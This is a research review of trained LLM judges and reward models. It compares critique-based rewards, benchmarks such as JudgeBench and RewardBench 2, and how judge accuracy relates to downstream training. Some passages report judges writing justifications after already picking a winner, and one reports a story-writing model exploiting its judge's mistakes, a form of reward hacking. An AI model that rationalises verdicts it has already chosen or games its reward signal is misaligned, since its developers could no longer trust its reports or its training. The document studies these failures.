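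In one example, Con-J judged two answers to a math problem about soldiers laying a 2,000-meter line. The soldiers average 350 meters a day for three days, and the problem asks how much they must lay on each of the last two days. The first answer subtracts wrongly and gets 700 meters, while the second correctly gets 475. Con-J picked the second, but its critique called both answers accurate and compared them on presentation. We can't tell from the critique whether the model detected the error without mentioning it or picked the right answer for a bad reason.

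The untrained model's verdicts became more accurate when Ye and colleagues gave it the critiques, and critiques from the most heavily trained version helped about as much as GPT-4o's. However, a critique usually reveals which answer its writer preferred, so the untrained model may have copied that choice without following the argument.

Tests with planted length and formatting biases showed that training with critiques also protected Con-J from misleading patterns in its data. For the formatting test, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answers in everyday language and the wrong ones in formal mathematical language. When every training pair had a planted pattern, all the models reached over 99% accuracy on the training data, so a judge could do very well on that data by learning only the pattern. Ye and colleagues argue that critiques help because they give the model a second target that depends less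 on the biased labels.

They also suggest that critiques did not help on ordinary test pairs because answers to mathematics problems already contain step-by-step reasoning, which leaves less for the judge to work out. The version trained without critiques also wrote none during testing, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from learning from critiques and how much comes from writing them.

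### SFR-Judge under MetaCritique

Wang and colleagues used MetaCritique to test SFR-Judge's critiques. The judges had to decide whether a single answer to a question was correct. MetaCritique uses GPT-4 to split a critique into simple true-or-false statements. Precision is the share of the judge's statements that GPT-4 accepts. Recall is the share of statements in GPT-4's own critique that the judge's critique covers, and F1 combines the two.

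| Source of the critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-70B | 93.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| SFR-Judge-12B | 89.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 77.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

SFR-Judge-70B's high precision is good evidence that it seldom invents faults, provided GPT-4 checks facts reliably. The recall scores mean less because GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques. Auto-J, which learned from GPT-4, has the highest recall despite its low precision. A person who names only the decisive error will score low on recall, even though that may be all a reader needs.

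### What a reward for the verdict alone does to critiques

Three studies from 2026 compared a judge rewarded only for its verdict with one whose reward also covered its critique. All three tested on HelpSteer3 but measured the critiques differently:

- Wang, Liu and colleagues split each human explanation into separate reasons and measured how many of them the judge also gave.
- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, had Gemini 3 Pro combine the annotators' comments into a reference critique. They then counted the right verdicts whose critiques missed its main points.
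- Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained judges that compare the responses on one criterion at a time. They measured how often these smaller verdicts were right, on criteria that people had also raised.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the verdict | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
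| The same, on creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Right verdicts with a flawed critique, 8B (lower is better) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| The same, 14B | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Right verdicts on single criteria (higher is better) | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

The verdict-only reward made the critiques worse in four of the five rows, but accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5% for Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge and from 72.8% to 74.9% for Chen and colleagues' judge. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen both judges improve.

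Some of the gain in the last column is expected, because these judges were trained to match reference critiques and then scored on how well they matched them. On the creative-writing test, which used different annotators, the judge ended only 1.4 points above its starting level. The decline under the verdict-only reward is stronger evidence because that reward did not favor or penalize any kind of critique.

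Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that, before training, 18% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training with the verdict-only reward raised this share to 62%, and training with the combined reward cut it to 0.05%. The researchers suggest that the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it.

### Rewards based on reference critiques

The January method, from Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives a judgement 1 point for a right verdict and none for a wrong one. It adds a bonus if the main points of the critique are similar enough to those in a human critique. Only the HelpSteer3 part of their 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. They kept updating this model as the judge changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during training. Giving the bonus only where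 a human critique existed worked less well than giving no bonus, probably because the judge was then trained on two conflicting standards.

The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The published average is 64.8%, but this does not match the seven published scores.) Each training step took 26% longer. A chat model trained with this judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so length does not explain the wins.

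Wang, Liu and colleagues also reward the order of the reasons. Suppose the human explanation contains four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matching reasons came first and second, the score would be 0.5. The reward equals this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 87.1% on RM-Bench when trained with this reward, compared with 84.9% when trained with a verdict-only reward. On JudgeBench it scored 82.0% compared with 75.7%, a difference of about 22 of the 350 pairs.

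*R-Align* rewards the judge only if its verdict is right and another model, gpt-oss-120b, finds that its critique captures the main points of a reference critique. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques, and for most of the training data it worked from the label alone. The judge therefore learns to match one model's justification of a known answer, which may differ from the annotators' reasons. Gemini also graded the final tests, including its own critiques. It had the lowest rate of flawed critiques, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, but because it graded itself, this is weak evidence of its quality as a judge.

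The strongest result in *R-Align* comes from using judges to supply rewards for training chat models. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%, but 40% of Qwen's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, compared with 59% of RRM's. A chat model trained with Qwen's rewards kept improving, while one trained with RRM's got much worse. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested this way, the trained models' performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of judgements in which both verdict and critique were right, and only 0.37 with verdict accuracy. The judges were few and closely related, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but a developer choosing a judge to supply rewards has good reason to test its critiques.

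### Checking each step of the evaluation

STEP-GRM, a November method from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is for judges that write their own criteria. Such a judge can settle on Response A and then declare A the winner on every criterion, and a reward based only on the final verdict will not penalize it. STEP-GRM therefore uses a second model to compare the two responses on each criterion. This model doesn't see the judge's verdict, and it answers A, B or tie. The judge earns reward for agreeing with the second model on each criterion and for reaching the right final verdict.

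To improve the criteria themselves, the developers add a reference rubric to the input and recompute the probability of the text the judge wrote. Training then gives more weight to the words that the rubric makes more probable. After training, the judge works without the rubric or the second model.

Removing either the second model or the reference rubric made the judge worse. Without the second model, the share of correct verdicts on individual criteria fell from 65.8% to 56.5%. Without the reference rubric, the score for how well the judge's criteria matched people's fell from 35.3 to 28.8. The second model also needed training, since an untrained 32-billion-parameter model in this role produced a worse judge than a trained 4-billion-parameter one. Final verdicts improved only modestly. The 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3% for the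 verdict-only version.

DeCert, from October, needs no reference critique. A critique can be valid without resembling a human one, Sun and colleagues argue. Their score for decision support depends instead on what the critique's verified claims establish about each criterion. Each criterion has a weight $\omega_k$ and a value $d_k$ between −1 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). If the critique establishes nothing about a criterion, DeCert assumes the worst for the chosen response. For a verdict of A, the support score is

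$$S = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \min_{d} \sum_k \omega_k d_k\Big)$$

For science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. A critique of the earlier prism question that shows only that A is correct and B is wrong gets a worst-case sum of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and a support score of 0.40. If it also shows that the responses are equal on instructions and completeness, the sum is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 and the score is about 0.63. This scoring encourages thorough critiques, but it is strict for a question where one wrong number should decide the verdict.

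With DeCert, the share of reasons whose conclusion does not follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported claims that one response is more correct fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%. DeCert also brought the judge's critiques closer to human ones, although it never trained on human critiques. The judge's score for matching human reasons rose from 0.206 to 0.262. Without the pairs that compare two correct verdicts by the quality of their critiques, it reached only 0.221.

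### Does the verdict depend on the critique?

None of these rewards can detect a judge that chooses by length and then writes an excellent critique. Some methods even train judges to justify a verdict that has already been chosen, since Selene Mini's and Con-J's data include critiques that a model wrote after being given the verdict.

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing dependence by changing an important fact in one response from each of 1,000 pairs. The Llama version of DeCert updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, compared with 64.5% before training, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. Its critiques therefore depend on the content of the responses, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the critiques reflect the model's internal decision process.

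Another result suggests that verdicts do not automatically follow from good reasons. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A more direct test would change a finding in a critique, for example from "B is wrong" to "B is right", and have the judge continue from there. If the verdict changed, it would depend on the text, although the model could still have leaned toward one response before writing the original critique.

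### When to read a critique and when to skip it

A critique is most useful when it makes a claim the reader can check, such as "96 / 16 is 6", rather than an unverifiable one such as "more comprehensive". Length may influence a verdict even if the critique doesn't mention it. A developer can test for this by lengthening one response without adding content and seeing whether the verdict changes.

A verdict can be right even when its critique is flawed. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' data, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Gemini's verdicts were right 82% of the time, and 26% of those right verdicts also came with flawed critiques. At these rates, about 39% of all its critiques would be flawed, and the verdict would still be right in just over half of those cases. That is little better than chance, so a reader who finds a serious flaw should judge the pair again.

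For large numbers of pairwise or binary judgements that nobody will read, a verdict alone often works as well as a verdict with a critique. Without critiques, all three sizes of SFR-Judge did almost as well on pairwise and binary tasks, but clearly worse on ratings. Critiques or private reasoning also matter when the judge has to find an error in a long solution, as they did for FARE-20B.

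## When does a trained judge beat a prompted frontier model?

The trained judges of 2023 came close to or beat GPT-4 on test sets that their developers had built. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) on other data in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They concluded that training had turned the models into task-specific classifiers that could not generally replace GPT-4.

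### Trained judges outside their own tests

Prometheus did better than GPT-4 on its own rating test, but it was trained only to rate answers. When it had to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right 24.6% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 84.2%. Having Prometheus rate each answer and then comparing the scores raised its accuracy to 54.2%. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, and their ratings correlated with Prometheus's labels at only about 0.4.

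Other tests kept to familiar protocols but changed the material. The table gives the range of accuracy across the trained judges in each test.

| Test | Trained judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversations with several turns | 49–55% | 67% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 53–70% | 94% |
| LLMBar, pairs in which the wrong answer looks better | 17–47% | 64–77% |
| HaluEval, invented facts | 45–63% | 72–85% |
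| SALAD-Bench, safety | 57–87% | 99% |

Guessing gives 50% on LLMBar, so on the misleading pairs the trained judges usually preferred the polished wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues tested whether these judges are really classifiers by training DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, while a 7-billion-parameter model that writes its verdicts scored 82.4%. The two were also about equal on Prometheus's data. The classifier did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the inputs were too long for it. The two models' individual verdicts also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4's, which is stronger evidence than similar accuracy that they judge in the same way.

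Some results fit this account less well. A safety-specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J could still make some use of new instructions. Adding examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

Auto-J also generalized better than the other three judges. It was trained both to rate and to compare responses, and it scored 72.2% on PandaLM's test, above PandaLM's own 69.0%. This suggests that the other judges generalized poorly partly because their training data were too narrow.

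### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

FARE is a good test because Xu and colleagues trained its judges on 2.5 million examples covering five tasks: comparing answers, rating them, checking them with a reference, checking them without one, and finding the faulty step in a solution. The judges' position consistency improved steadily as they were trained on more data. It also improved in an earlier run that started from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

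However, training a judge on more fields can make it less accurate in the first one. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then added code, then safety. Its RewardBench accuracy in mathematics fell from 96.4% to 94.0% when they added code, and to 92.6% when they added safety, though the final judge was still better than the untrained model in all three fields. They addressed this by training a separate judge for each field and then having one student model learn from all of them, which raised the average score by about 5% relative to training on the mixture.

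On JudgeBench, FARE-20B scores three times as high as Selene Mini. We need to compare each judge with the model it started from to see how much of that gap comes from judge training. The scores below are consistent accuracy, and the untrained Llama score comes from Whitehouse and colleagues.

| Judge | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.3% | 21.1% |
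| J1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| FARE-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base after a first round of SFT | 48.3% | 55.7% |
| FARE-20B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | | 84.9% | |

FARE-20B beat Selene Mini by 43 points, but its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, already beat Selene Mini's starting model, Llama, by 27. Selene Mini scored lower than Llama, although the two ran with different prompts, which may explain some of the loss. Without judge training, gpt-oss-20B beat J1-8B by 17 points.

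On JudgeBench, FARE-20B, a judge trained from gpt-oss-20B in 2025, beat GPT-4o, a leading general model from 2024 that scored 50.3%, but did much worse than GPT-5, also from 2025. Of the 350 pairs, FARE-20B judged 17 more correctly than gpt-oss-20B did before the training, and GPT-5 judged 72 more correctly than FARE-20B. Part of GPT-5's lead may come from longer reasoning, because it ran at its default medium reasoning setting while gpt-oss ran at low.

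The picture changes with the task:

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningJudgeBench, varied reasoning | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| ProcessBench, finding the faulty step | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| When2Call, choosing whether to use a tool | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |

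FARE-20B matches GPT-5 on the last two tests, which are also the ones where training helped most. Its training data included many examples of finding faulty steps, and preference pairs from the same source as When2Call. So although broad training has made judges much more versatile than those of 2023, they still do best on the kinds of tasks they were trained on.

Training can also add little when the starting model is already strong. In April 2026, *Preference Prediction on RewardBench 2*, on the benchmark-results website Wizwand, listed scores for the same kind of reasoning judge built on two models. Training raised Tulu3-8B-SFT from about 35% to 45.6%, but lowered the stronger Qwen3-8B from 69.7% to 67.6%. Similarly, for images, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* that untrained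 Qwen3-VL models did better on their benchmark than other models of comparable size, including specialized judges.

### Standings in 2026

Two lists from January 2026 rank a range of judges, one on RewardBench 2 and the other on JudgeBench. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* ranks CE-RM-4B, a trained judge with 4 billion parameters, first with a score of 76.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted general model, scored 75.9. Other versions of CE-RM-4B scored 75.9 and 74.6, so the two models are best treated as tied, which is still impressive for a model as small as CE-RM-4B. CompassJudger-1-32B, a trained judge from 2024 with eight times as many parameters, scored 56.5.

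General models hold every place on Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* leaderboard, led by DeepSeek-V3 at 84.2% and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking at 83.9%. The leaderboard probably doesn't use consistent accuracy, a stricter measure, because it lists DeepSeek-R1 at 80.5%, while Xu and colleagues report 68.9% for that model under consistent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's 84.2% therefore can't safely be compared with FARE-20B's 64.3%.

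Both lists predate GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a trained judge that tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash in January may not match these newer models. But larger models don't help equally on every task. On the hard queries in *AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark of 3,808 tool-using workflows from August 2026, judges of all sizes leveled off at 77% to 82% when they had no correct answer to consult. Frontier models led only slightly, so a small judge loses little accuracy on this kind of work.

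### Narrow criteria

The clearest win for trained judges is on narrow yes-or-no criteria. Zangooei and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter judge, which learned partly from pairs of responses written to get opposite labels, with prompted frontier models. The scores are macro-F1:

| Criterion | GPT 5.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Trained 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-generated or human | 35.9 | 53.9 | 74.2 |
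| Free of criminal content | 72.5 | 68.7 | 91.3 |
| Free of harmful content | 83.7 | 75.4 | 89.6 |
| Free of hallucination | 87.5 | 91.0 | 99.6 |
| Tool inputs come from the context | 91.2 | 92.0 | 89.9 |
| Factually correct | 85.7 | 90.6 | 97.7 |
| Average | 76.1 | 78.6 | 90.4 |

The special pairs account for little of this lead. Ordinary training on yes-or-no examples already gave an average of 87.9 with only about 400 to 700 labeled responses per criterion, a number most developers could collect.

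But the comparison gives the trained judge an advantage unrelated to skill. It was trained on hundreds of examples of where the labelers drew the line, while the frontier models each had a single run with a prompt and no examples. Where the line falls is sometimes a matter of convention, most obviously for whether a passage reads as AI-generated, since those labels are a vote among five models. Without that criterion, the trained judge averages 93.6, GPT 5.6 84.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 83.5, so the lead shrinks from 11.8 points to 9.5.

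The prompt for the criminal-content criterion asks whether a response contains illegal or criminal content, but the labels come from a dataset that marks responses as safe or unsafe in general. A model that follows the prompt faithfully is marked wrong when a response is unsafe but not criminal. The trained judge can learn from the labels that "criminal" here means "unsafe". The frontier models did slightly better on tool inputs, where the labels depend less on convention.

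This is still an advantage for a developer who has to apply a particular standard and can show it more easily than describe it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would close if the frontier models got a more exact rubric or twenty labeled examples. That would be easy to test, and I would want to see the result before concluding that a frontier model can't do the job.

A broadly trained judge can also be trained further for a narrow task. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B on another 15,000 pairs about code. Its accuracy at judging the quality of test cases, already 11.7 points above gpt-oss-20B's, rose by another 10.5 points. Its average score over three coding tasks passed that of gpt-oss-120B, a model six times its size.

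### Sending the uncertain cases to a stronger model

A developer can also use both kinds of judge. In the method that Huang and colleagues call CascadedEval, the trained judge evaluates everything, and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half of the cases on which the trained judge is least certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the judge's token probabilities, averaged over the $T$ tokens of its output, minus the same quantity for the model it started from:

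$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(H_t^{\text{judge}} - H_t^{\text{base}}\right), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and one that gives each 0.5 has 0.69. Subtracting the base model's entropy is meant to isolate the confidence that came from judge training. That confidence should be high only on familiar material.

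Over four test sets, JudgeLM alone averaged 69.7% and GPT-4 alone averaged 78.9%. A combination of the two, which used an uncertainty measure to choose half of the cases to send to GPT-4, averaged 77.5% with half as many calls to the more expensive model. Sending a random half would have averaged about 74.3%, so the uncertainty measure added roughly three points. These results are for 2023 models, and a modern judge may be confidently wrong on different cases.

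### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

People use judges to choose among answers, check them and train other models. Malik and colleagues observe that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching progress in the systems that use them. The link between benchmark scores and downstream performance seems strongest when the judge only has to choose. Nathan Lambert, first author of the original RewardBench, says in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that scores on RewardBench 2 track performance in selecting answers and filtering data. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* also reports a strong correlation between its scores and performance on downstream tasks.

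Choosing among answers resembles a benchmark closely, but the size of the benefit can still be surprising. Xu and colleagues had judges pick one of ten answers to each problem. The table compares FARE-20B with the model it started from, with both writing critiques, and gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Problems | Model that wrote the answers | No judge | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | Perfect choice |
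|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-72B | 63.0 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| CHAMP (mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 60.0 |
| CHAMP (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 85.6 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 39.3 | 41.2 | 56.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 60.2 |

Judge training added 20 points in the first row, far more than the 5 points it added on JudgeBench. That gain may be so large because some of FARE's training problems also came from the MATH collection. On BigCodeBench, the gain is only one or two points. The smaller FARE-8B sometimes made results worse, as on CHAMP, where its choices lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score from 75.2% to 70.0%. Xu and colleagues did not try GPT-5 in this role, so the experiment shows the value of judge training but not whether a trained judge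 beats a frontier model.

FARE was also used to check answers while training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO. The judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the model's answer matched it, which is difficult when the same answer is written in different ways, such as "0.5" and "one half". With FARE-20B as the checker, the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2. The final score was 14.1% higher than with simple text matching, which puts text matching at about 39.6. Text matching alone would therefore have produced nearly half of the rise, and FARE-20B added between five and six points. There was no run with gpt-oss-20B without judge training as the checker. It might have done nearly as well, since it scored 83.6% on a hard test of this skill, compared with 85.1% for FARE-20B.

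### When the more accurate judge is the worse teacher

Accuracy is a poorer guide when a judge's scores are used as rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues varied how prompted judges graded answers to medical and scientific questions, then used the grades to train small models with GRPO. The judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, giving either a yes or no or a rating from 0 to 10.

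With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. Yet training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, probably because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. If eight answers all mention a drug's side effects, some in a word and some in detail, a yes-or-no judge may give them all the same reward, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. A rating can separate them even if it is less reliable for deciding which answers deserve a "yes". Consistent with this, ratings reduced the number of tied rewards in every setting.

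The effect is modest. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons, and many of the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

Judges were more consistently useful for choosing answers. Having a judge pick the best of four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of revision based on a judge's feedback helped in all eight settings. Using a judge to steer an answer as it was being written was riskier, and made Llama-3.1-8B worse on science questions at every budget tested. The judges used the same criteria as the final grader, which a deployed system often won't have.

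Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a sharper conflict in creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by votes. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges, some with SFT to give only a verdict and others with GRPO to reason first. With each small judge's preferences, they trained a story writer using DPO on new pairs of stories that the writer produced during training.

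The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the non-reasoning judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the reference gave higher ratings to the writers trained by the non-reasoning judges.

Training a judge can raise its accuracy without lasting benefit to a writer trained with it. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with that judge reached a peak rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a writer trained with the same judge before GRPO. A plausible explanation is that the writer learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which cannot be detected by testing the judge on a fixed set of human stories. For judges that gave only a verdict, training helped throughout, and the writer's peak rating was 961 with the trained judge, compared with 476 with the untrained one.

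The reference judge in this study also gives only a verdict, so it may favor the same kinds of responses as the judges that won. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. In the March 2026 study of models trained against judges, the reference was a reasoning model, and the reasoning judges trained on its explanations did best. Both results could mean that a judge appears to be a good source of rewards when it resembles the reference judge. Reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone had no advantage as a source of rewards in either study, however well they scored on the benchmark.
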